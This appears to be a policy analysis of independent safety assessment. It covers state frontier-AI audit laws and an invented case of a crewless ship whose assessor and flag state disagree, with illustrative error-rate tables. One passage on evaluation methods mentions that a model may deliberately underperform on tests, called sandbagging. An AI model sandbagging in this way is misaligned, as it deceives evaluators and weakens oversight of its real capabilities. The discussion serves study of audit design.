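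Large developers will also pay fees that fund the state's oversight. The new office could use the money to hire evaluators the developers did not choose, if its budget and powers allow. For now, DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar except for Illinois's audits, so the break-in finding would probably have about the same force in New York as in California.

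In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This is another case in which the assessed company hires its assessor.

The audits are also narrower than a safety assessment. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that they confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. If the framework in the example didn't rule out releasing a model that can break into business software, an auditor could find that the company had complied fully. Because the audit is annual, it might take place months after the release. Still, companies that expect an audit have reason to keep better records and to avoid promises they don't intend to keep, although avoiding such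 promises could also make their frameworks vaguer.

### Registered and licensed verifiers

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence.

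According to a legislative digest that CalMatters reproduces, AB 1405 bars auditors from accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it, conducting an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, or retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

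The 2025 version of SB 813 could have given certified developers a defense in lawsuits, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Such a defense would have given favorable findings considerable legal force, and developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. A later version, described in another California Assembly analysis, would have set up a commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with California law and one to reward systems that substantially exceeded its requirements.

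The news service MLex (2026) calls the two signed laws a first step toward future auditing requirements. They are useful mainly because a later law could rely on auditors whom the state has already registered and can discipline. By themselves, they would do little about the launch in the example, because a registered auditor's warning can protect the public only if someone is required to hear it and respond.

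Another California bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, Washenko (2026) reported on December 7 in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Like in-house assessors, these auditors could raise the break-in problem months before launch, but they might also grow close to the developer's staff.

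### Are the methods and the auditors ready?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A model may have seen the test questions during training, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The break-in finding could overstate real-world capability if the test software was easier to attack than the software companies run.

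The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 partly for this reason. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public meetings, the Chamber argued that a registry was premature without objective standards for judging auditors and could lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. Supporters compared AI auditors with the accountants who check financial statements. That comparison supports having auditors, but it doesn't resolve the Chamber's objection, because accountants have detailed standards to apply.

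Methods for testing advanced AI models are immature, which is a reason to limit what a finding can do. Letting one disputed test automatically block a release would be unwise. But a rule could still require the developer to send the result to a regulator and explain why it disagrees, which would take much less certainty about the test. Outside testers have found problems that developers then fixed, so the methods are useful in some cases.

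The shortage of auditors is harder to solve quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized organizations and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety assessment. If many states suddenly required thorough audits, firms might produce poor ones to meet demand. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation and training for academics. Illinois has allowed about a year and a half between signing and the first audits. The EU's Code excuses signatories that can't find a qualified evaluator, which is practical but gives developers little reason to search hard.

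Price is a weaker objection for the largest companies. For a developer at California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue. The time engineers spend answering the auditor's questions may cost more than the auditor's fee.

### Secrecy and false assurance

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A full report on the break-in ability could help criminals reproduce it, and a careless employee of an auditor with access to the model weights could leak something worth billions of dollars. Auditors can reduce these risks by working at the developer's premises or on its computers. Anthropic and the UK institute have also tested a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's questions, though only with small models that were not in commercial use.

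An evaluator's conclusion can be made public even when the details stay secret. METR read an unredacted version of one developer's safety document and then stated publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. A law could require a similar statement whenever a developer withholds part of an evaluator's report. Regulators could receive the whole report in confidence, as California's emergency office already does with summaries of internal risks.

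A favorable audit could also lead people to trust a dangerous model. The developer might change the model a week after the audit, or the auditor might have checked only the safest product. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assurance level and the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that a certificate lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. That would help insurers and regulators who read such reports closely. But most customers would probably see only that the company had passed an audit, and developers have little reason to advertise that the audit provided only the lowest level of assurance.

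## What should happen when an assessor and a flag state disagree?

The *Petrel*'s flag state has read the assessor's report on the late turns near fishing boats and still wants to approve the ship. Current law lets it do so without explaining why. The table compares current law with four alternatives. These are simplified rules to test on an invented ship, not proposals before IMO.

| Rule | What happens to the *Petrel* | Whether present treaties allow it |
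|---|---|---|
| The flag state decides freely | It sails as soon as the flag state approves it | Yes |
| The flag state decides but must publish its reasons for departing from the finding | It sails, and the fishermen can read why the flag state discounted the late turns | Yes |
| A negative finding holds until a second assessor, chosen by neither side, has reported | It waits for a fixed period, and then the flag state decides | Yes, if a flag state adopts the rule for its own ships |
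| The assessor has a veto | It stays in port until the assessor agrees | Yes, as national law, but the flag state still answers for every certificate |
| The dispute goes to an international panel, or the flag state notifies port and coastal states | A panel decides, or the neighboring country decides whether to let the ship in | Notification, yes; a binding panel, only if the states involved consent |

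### Who should have the last word?

Deciding how close a crewless ship may pass to a fishing boat partly means deciding how much risk people should bear for cheaper freight. Voters who dislike the decision can vote out a government, but not the engineering firm that assessed the ship. The treaties also make the flag state responsible for the ship and its certificates, and it would be odd to hold a government responsible for a decision it had no power to change.

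This accountability is weaker at sea than on land. The fishermen live in the neighboring country and can't vote in the flag state's elections. If the owner picked the flag for convenience, most of the flag state's own voters will never hear of the *Petrel*.

Registers also compete for ships, and a government without software engineers may be unable to tell a sound objection from a weak one. According to IMO, delegates at the May 2026 meeting mentioned "recurrent" findings in audits of member states about how governments delegate work to recognized organizations and oversee them. These are reasons to give the assessor more power.

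However, a binding finding puts more pressure on whoever makes it. When findings are only advisory, the *Petrel*'s supplier can tolerate an objection, because the flag state may approve the ship anyway. If an objection could stop the ship, the supplier would have more reason to drop the firm. Suppose the chance of losing the supplier's future business in the earlier payoff model rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Refusing to pass the ship would then cost the firm $1.8 million instead of $1 million, and would be cheaper than a false pass only if the chance of someone discovering the false pass exceeded 9 percent, up from 5 percent. A minister who wanted the ship approved would also start to lobby the assessor. Giving findings more force without changing who appoints the assessor could therefore make them less reliable.

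### How much a pass or a failure tells the flag state

Suppose companies submit 1,000 crewless ships for approval and 100 are unsafe. All the figures in this example are invented. A strict assessor fails 80 percent of the unsafe ships and 10 percent of the safe ones, so it passes 830 ships, 20 of them unsafe, and fails 170, 80 of them unsafe. A lenient assessor fails 30 percent of the unsafe ships and 2 percent of the safe ones, so it passes 952 ships, 70 of them unsafe, and fails 48, 30 of them unsafe.

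| Assessor | Unsafe ships it fails | Safe ships it fails | Chance that a ship it passed is unsafe | Chance that a ship it failed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 10% | 2.4% | 47% |
| Lenient | 30% | 2% | 7.4% | 62.5% |
| Overcautious | 95% | 40% | 0.9% | 21% |

A lenient assessor lets doubtful ships through, so its pass is weaker evidence that a ship is safe. The few ships it fails tend to have something plainly wrong with them, which makes its failures stronger evidence. If the *Petrel*'s assessor is lenient because the company chose and pays it, its objection deserves more weight than the same objection from a firm that risks no business by objecting.

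This is a reason to treat a pass and a failure differently. A flag state could give a pass no special force but let a failure at least delay approval. EU railway law tends toward the opposite, because it restricts the authority once the company has declared that the risks are under control.

The argument depends on a lenient assessor dropping its weakest objections first. If it dropped half of the strict assessor's objections at random, it would fail 40 percent of unsafe ships and 5 percent of safe ones, and a failed ship would still have a 47 percent chance of being unsafe. If it kept paperwork objections that are cheap to fix and dropped those that are expensive to fix, it might fail 30 percent of unsafe ships and 5 percent of safe ones. The chance that a failed ship was unsafe would fall to 40 percent. The study of factory audits could not show which kind of finding auditors leave out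 when the factory pays.

The conclusion reverses if the assessor is overcautious. Almost four out of five ships it fails are safe, so its objections are a poor reason to keep a ship in port. An assessor might be overcautious because it fears lawsuits or has ties to a rival supplier that would profit if the *Petrel*'s software failed.

The chance that a failed ship is unsafe also depends on the share of submitted ships that are unsafe. If that share were only 2 percent, a ship that the strict assessor failed would have a 14 percent chance of being unsafe, and one that the lenient assessor failed would have a 23 percent chance. A failure from the lenient assessor would still be stronger evidence that a ship is unsafe, but most of the ships that either assessor failed would be safe.

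A flag state can't yet measure any of these rates for crewless ships. It can only guess which row of the table an assessor belongs in, based on who appointed and paid it, what else it sells, and to whom.

### Deciding freely, or with published reasons

Someone has to be able to overrule an assessor, because even the strict one in the example fails 90 safe ships, more than half of the ships it fails. If the flag state can decide freely, it can correct those mistakes quickly, which helps the owners of safe ships. But a register could also use that freedom to approve the *Petrel* because it wants the rest of the owner's fleet, and no outsider would learn that it had set aside an objection.

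If the flag state had to publish its reasons, it would need to explain why the simulations with several fishing boats did not worry it. If it wrote that no simulated run had ended in a collision, the insurer could ask how many runs there were and how close the boats came. The fishermen's association could hire an engineer to answer the argument. Another flag state later receiving an application for the same software would know about the problem.

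Governments can evade this rule fairly easily. An official could use the same vague paragraph for every ship or withhold the details as commercially confidential. A flag state could also stop asking for outside verification, so that there is no finding to depart from. The company might persuade the assessor to raise doubts only in conversation. Koopman asks about this practice inside vehicle companies, where an opinion may stay verbal "to avoid a paper trail in case things go wrong later". The assessor would have to send a written finding directly to the Administration to prevent this.

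SOLAS already requires governments to give reasons in related situations. Regulation I/4 lets a flag state exempt a ship with novel features from certain chapters, but the state must send IMO the details and its reasons, which IMO circulates to other governments. Under regulation I/5, a flag state that accepts an equivalent to required equipment must send IMO the particulars and a report on any trials.

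For navigation rules, regulation V/3 requires the flag state to report new exemptions and equivalents each year, with reasons. The flag state must also have considered their effect on the safety of all other ships, which would include the fishing boats. However, if it approved the *Petrel* in January, the report might not be due until the following January. None of these regulations requires the flag state to mention that an assessor objected. Publishing reasons would therefore extend a duty that governments have already accepted, and a flag state could start publishing them without changing the treaty.

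### Waiting for a second assessor

Under the third rule, the objection would suspend approval of the *Petrel* while another firm examined the dispute. Neither the company nor the flag state would choose that firm. A third body could pick it by lot from a list or, if there are too few firms for a lottery, appoint one from outside the region.

To see what a second opinion could achieve, suppose a second strict assessor with the same error rates examines the 170 ships that the first one failed in the earlier example.

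| Second assessor's finding | Ships | Unsafe ships among them | Chance that a ship is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also fails the ship | 73 | 64 | 88% |
| Passes the ship | 97 | 16 | 16% |

The second assessor clears 81 of the 90 safe ships that the first one wrongly failed, which helps their owners a good deal. The flag state also learns which objections to take most seriously. But a ship with one failure and one pass still has a 16 percent chance of being unsafe, compared with 10 percent for the average submitted ship, so the second report shouldn't simply cancel the first. If the *Petrel* received a split verdict, the flag state might approve it on condition that the master steers whenever several fishing boats are nearby.

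These figures are valid only if the two assessors make their mistakes independently. If both relied on the supplier's simulator, and its fishing boats always held a steady course, both could overlook the same danger. The second assessor should at least design its own test encounters.

It should also report facts and judgments separately. A second opinion may settle how close the ship comes to a boat when it turns late, but the flag state still has to decide what distance is acceptable.

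The delay makes the rule open to abuse. The *Petrel* would miss 120 crossings during a 60-day hold, and a small developer might run out of money while it waited. A competitor with influence over the first assessor could use an objection to cause this harm, even if the second assessor later rejected it. It would discourage such abuse to allow a hold only for written objections that name a hazard and the evidence for it, and to set a fixed deadline after which the flag state could decide even without a second report.

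The company can avoid a hold more simply by hiring an assessor that never objects. The lenient assessor in the example would trigger a hold for only 30 of the 100 unsafe ships. A flag state could partly make up for this by also sending some passed ships to a second assessor. If it picked one in five at random, a strict second assessor would examine about 14 of the 70 unsafe ships that the lenient one had passed, and fail about 11 of them.

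A flag state could introduce the hold now for ships under the MASS Code. IMO lets flag states follow an alternative approval process, and the company must agree on an assessment plan with the flag state either way. They could write the hold into that plan before either knows whether the assessor will object. The hold would be harder to apply to conventional equipment such as lifeboats, because SOLAS provides that certificates "shall be issued" to ships that comply.

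### A veto, and the pressure to pass

According to Koopman, a negative assessment of a robotaxi may act as a veto on its release, become a list of problems that the company must fix first, or serve as a guideline that senior managers regularly ignore. He warns that an advisory board without an absolute veto is probably no substitute for an independent safety assessment.

Koopman favors requiring a positive finding before release. A company close to a deadline is under pressure to release on time, and if nothing else prevents it, the company can release a product its own assessor doubts. If release requires a positive finding, pressure to meet the date becomes what Koopman calls "pressure to succeed at independent assessment", because managers who care about the deadline have to care about the assessment too. The requirement also protects managers who want to delay, since they can tell investors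 that they have no choice.

In the *Petrel*'s case, the requirement would give the supplier's chief executive a reason to have engineers work on the fishing boat problem instead of arguing that it doesn't matter. Koopman concedes that any incentive system can go wrong but thinks this one is more productive than rewarding people for meeting a deadline.

The weakness is that the supplier can pass assessment either by improving the software or by finding an assessor who will approve it as it is. Koopman's own article includes an example of the second, in which a head of engineering threatens to fire the assessor and hire someone who will sign.

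Suppose the invented error rates apply to a company that may try up to three assessors, changes nothing between attempts and uses the first passing assessment it gets.

| What the company may do | Unsafe ships that get a pass | Chance that a passed ship is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Use one strict assessor | 20% | 2.4% |
| Try up to three strict assessors | 49% | 5.1% |
| Use one lenient assessor | 70% | 7.4% |
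| Try up to three lenient assessors | 97% | 9.8% |

With three lenient assessors to choose from, the requirement barely reduces the share of unsafe ships from the 10 percent that were unsafe before assessment. The calculation again assumes that assessors make errors independently, so it overstates the effect of having a choice when the fault is one that every competent firm would notice. It understates that effect if the company first asks around to find the most lenient firm.

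Koopman's argument therefore holds only if the company can't easily replace its assessor. A flag state could appoint the assessor itself, or require each new assessor to read the previous one's findings and explain any differences from its own. The company could still resubmit the *Petrel* after changing the software, and the original assessor would be well placed to judge whether the change had worked.

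A veto that a shipowner can't avoid by going elsewhere is powerful enough to need limits. It helps the fishermen, but also the operators of crewed ships that compete with the *Petrel*. The assessor gains bargaining power and could raise its fee. If the assessor is overcautious, nobody can correct it, and the blocked ship will make no voyages that could show the assessor was wrong. The veto might also make it easier for the assessor to claim a flag state's immunity from lawsuits.

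Present treaties leave a flag state free to refuse approval, so it can give the assessor a veto by passing a law that requires it to refuse whenever the assessor objects. But it would still be responsible under SOLAS for a ship that the assessor had wrongly cleared. Governments would have to write the veto into SOLAS or the mandatory MASS Code to impose it on all flag states.

A narrower veto seems easier to defend. The flag state would set the standard, such as a minimum passing distance of 200 meters, and the assessor could block approval only if the ship failed to meet it in tests. The government would still decide how much risk is acceptable, but it couldn't ignore a failed test. This would not have resolved the dispute over the *Petrel*, because its flag state had set no minimum distance for groups of fishing boats.

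### An international panel

A panel could take the decision away from a flag state that profits from the ship's registration. The neighboring country would gain most, since it could challenge the approval before the panel. Small flag states might also welcome experts they could not afford to employ.

No such panel exists for individual ships. The closest equivalent is the fact-finding procedure in Annex VIII of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Two countries in a dispute about navigation can agree to ask a tribunal of specialists to establish the facts, and its findings bind both countries unless they agree otherwise. IMO keeps the list of navigation experts. The *Petrel*'s flag state and its neighbor could use this procedure to find out how the ship behaves among fishing boats. But the assessor and the fishermen couldn't start it, and a flag state that expected to lose could decline.

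A permanent panel with power over unwilling governments would need a new treaty or an amendment to an existing one. Governments would presumably nominate its members, and many governments have their own shipyards, registers and software companies. A country whose companies were a year behind the *Petrel*'s supplier would benefit from a slow and demanding panel. A panel that only published an opinion would be easier to set up, and governments would have less reason to try to control it.

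### Warning port and coastal states

A simpler option is for the flag state to notify the countries on the *Petrel*'s route, before the first voyage, that an assessor has objected and why. The neighbor could then use its existing powers, such as refusing entry to its ports until its own expert has examined the ship.

SOLAS comes close to this in one place, regulation I/4. When a flag state exempts a ship with novel features, the safety requirements it sets instead must be acceptable to the governments of the countries the ship will visit. But the regulation covers only exemptions from the chapters on construction, fire safety, lifesaving equipment and radio. The neighbor might therefore have a say about the *Petrel*'s missing lifeboats but not, under this regulation, about its collision avoidance.

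A coastal state may also have concerns that a safety assessor never examined. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) argues from an advanced draft of the MASS Code that the code generally addresses risks to autonomous systems and neglects risks they cause. For instance, a ship's sensors might unintentionally collect information about the coast, or its equipment might interfere with local communications. Either could call into question the ship's right of innocent passage, the right to cross another country's territorial sea without harming that country's peace or security.

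Friedman's point matters for notification because a coastal state may have motives other than safety. The *Petrel*'s neighbor could cite the assessor's objection when its real concern was surveillance or protecting its own shipping companies. A 1923 convention on maritime ports limits this somewhat by requiring its parties to treat one another's ships equally in their ports. A neighbor bound by it would have trouble excluding the *Petrel* while admitting its own crewless ships with similar software.

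The warning also has to be specific. If every flag state reported every reservation about every ship, port officials would soon stop reading the warnings. A useful warning would name the hazard, the software version and any limits the flag state had imposed.

### Proposals from governments, industry and unions

So far the debate at IMO has been about how to gather experience in the experience-building phase that will precede the mandatory Code, with little attention to disputes. In submissions on this phase, Norway and its co-sponsors suggested drawing on earlier phases for other IMO rules, Japan proposed collecting feedback in three categories, and Russia reported on the use of autonomous ships under its own flag. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, asked for standardized data, strict timelines and a record of barriers to adopting the technology. As IMO summarizes them,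 none of these submissions includes a procedure for disagreements between an assessor and a flag state.

One Sea's proposal could still affect such disputes. If an assessor's objection delayed a ship, a company would be entitled to report it as a barrier to the technology. If the form left out the assessor's reasons, governments would learn about the delay but not what the assessor had found.

Shipping Australia's *IMO's autonomous ship code* argues that the experience-building phase should be a stress test of the Code, not a passive reporting exercise. A disputed approval would be a good test case. Governments could, for example, give the *Petrel*'s file to a second flag state and compare the two decisions.

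At the May meeting, some delegations also wanted the phase to take account of the practical implications for port and coastal states. A proposal on notification would fit naturally into that work. Austria and other governments separately argued for performance standards for AI in ships' navigation and radio equipment. One view was that it was too early to add a new item to the next meeting's agenda. The committee instead invited interested governments to work with the sponsors on proposing a non-mandatory instrument on AI in safety-critical equipment at a later session. Such standards could make some disagreements easier to resolve by replacing questions of judgment with questions of measurement.

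The classification societies want clearer requirements for a similar reason. IACS's *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)* (2026), a position paper, calls the absence of clear requirements the main obstacle to autonomous ships. IACS argues that nobody can properly define or carry out verification without specific requirements for hardware and software. It also wants a clear boundary between classification and statutory work, because otherwise some matters may be covered by neither. It is preparing recommendations on risk assessment and on communications with autonomous ships.

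Clearer requirements would reduce the number of disputes, but the position paper doesn't propose how to handle those that remain. More detailed rules would also make an objection about a danger they omit look weaker than it does now.

*Towards MASS social implementation* (2023), by the classification society ClassNK, accepts that some problems with autonomous navigation will appear only in use. It proposes a vulnerability database and a way to collect defects and near misses after ships enter service, so that regulators can update their requirements and third parties their evaluation methods. This would help to show whether the assessor or the flag state was right. If the *Petrel* sailed over its assessor's objection, reports of close encounters with fishing boats would reach the database long before there were enough collisions to judge from. But the owner would have to report them honestly,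 and each report would be evidence against its own ship.

Unions have concentrated on the people who operate autonomous ships. In March 2025 the International Transport Workers' Federation and the shipmasters' federation IFSMA joined Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and the Nautical Institute in a draft submission, Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), which proposed restructuring and rewriting the chapter. Seafarers have useful knowledge of how fishing boats behave, but they also stand to lose jobs to crewless ships. A union could reasonably help design the tests for the *Petrel*, but giving it a veto would raise the same difficulty as giving one to a rival supplier.

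Insurers led none of the submissions on autonomous ships that IMO lists for the May meeting, but they don't need IMO's permission to act. The *Petrel*'s insurer could refuse cover unless a second assessor of its choosing examined the late turns. For any owner who needs the insurance, this would work like the third rule, although another insurer might not require it.

### A body that reviews the assessors

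Governments and classification societies have made more progress on the related problem of checking the organizations that assess ships. The International Quality Assessment Review Body (IQARB) reviews the quality of recognized organizations. So far it covers members of IACS, and it should later cover others. By May 2026 it had issued factual statements on 12 IACS members.

From the early 1990s, an observer appointed by IMO's Secretary-General followed the societies' own quality certification scheme and reported back at no cost to IMO. In 2025 the Maritime Safety Committee paused that role and agreed that IMO should pay for any future observer at IQARB. IACS's *Comments on document MSC 111/21/4 pertaining to the assessment of the development* (2026) supports the change and recognizes the importance of an observer who is "entirely independent of the body it is observing". The societies thus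 accept that the person who observes their reviewer should be independent of it, though they don't have the same independence from the shipowners who pay them.

In May 2026 the committee agreed that an observer was needed and asked IMO's Council to consider the budget. One view at the meeting was that IQARB's statements help governments oversee recognized organizations but must not replace that oversight.

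IQARB reviews organizations and does not settle disputes about individual ships, so it couldn't decide whether the *Petrel* turns early enough. It could help with the third rule by keeping the list from which the second assessor is chosen, since it already examines these organizations and would know which of them had done careless work. It would first need to cover engineering firms that aren't recognized organizations, like the one that doubts the *Petrel*.

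### Combining the rules

The temporary hold seems the best of the five rules for objections about danger to people outside the ship, if the flag state also publishes its reasons and notifies the countries on the route. The flag state would keep the final decision, so the government that the treaties hold responsible could still correct an overcautious assessor. But it couldn't approve the *Petrel* until another firm had examined the late turns, and it would have to justify its decision to the neighboring country whose fishermen bear the risk.

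This combination also puts less pressure on the first assessor than a veto would. Its objection would delay the ship but not decide whether the ship is approved, and the supplier would know that getting rid of the firm would not remove the objection from the file. The second assessor would face more pressure, so neither side should choose it. It should also agree not to work for the supplier or its competitors for a few years afterwards. In a field with so few experts, some firms would refuse those terms, and the fee might have to be high.

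The case for a hold is weaker when an objection concerns only the owner's property. If the assessor thought the *Petrel*'s engine would wear out early, the owner and insurer could decide for themselves whether to accept the risk.

A flag state that adopted these rules alone might lose ships to registers without them. But owners would gain little by switching registers if the neighbor admitted disputed ships only after a neutral second assessment.
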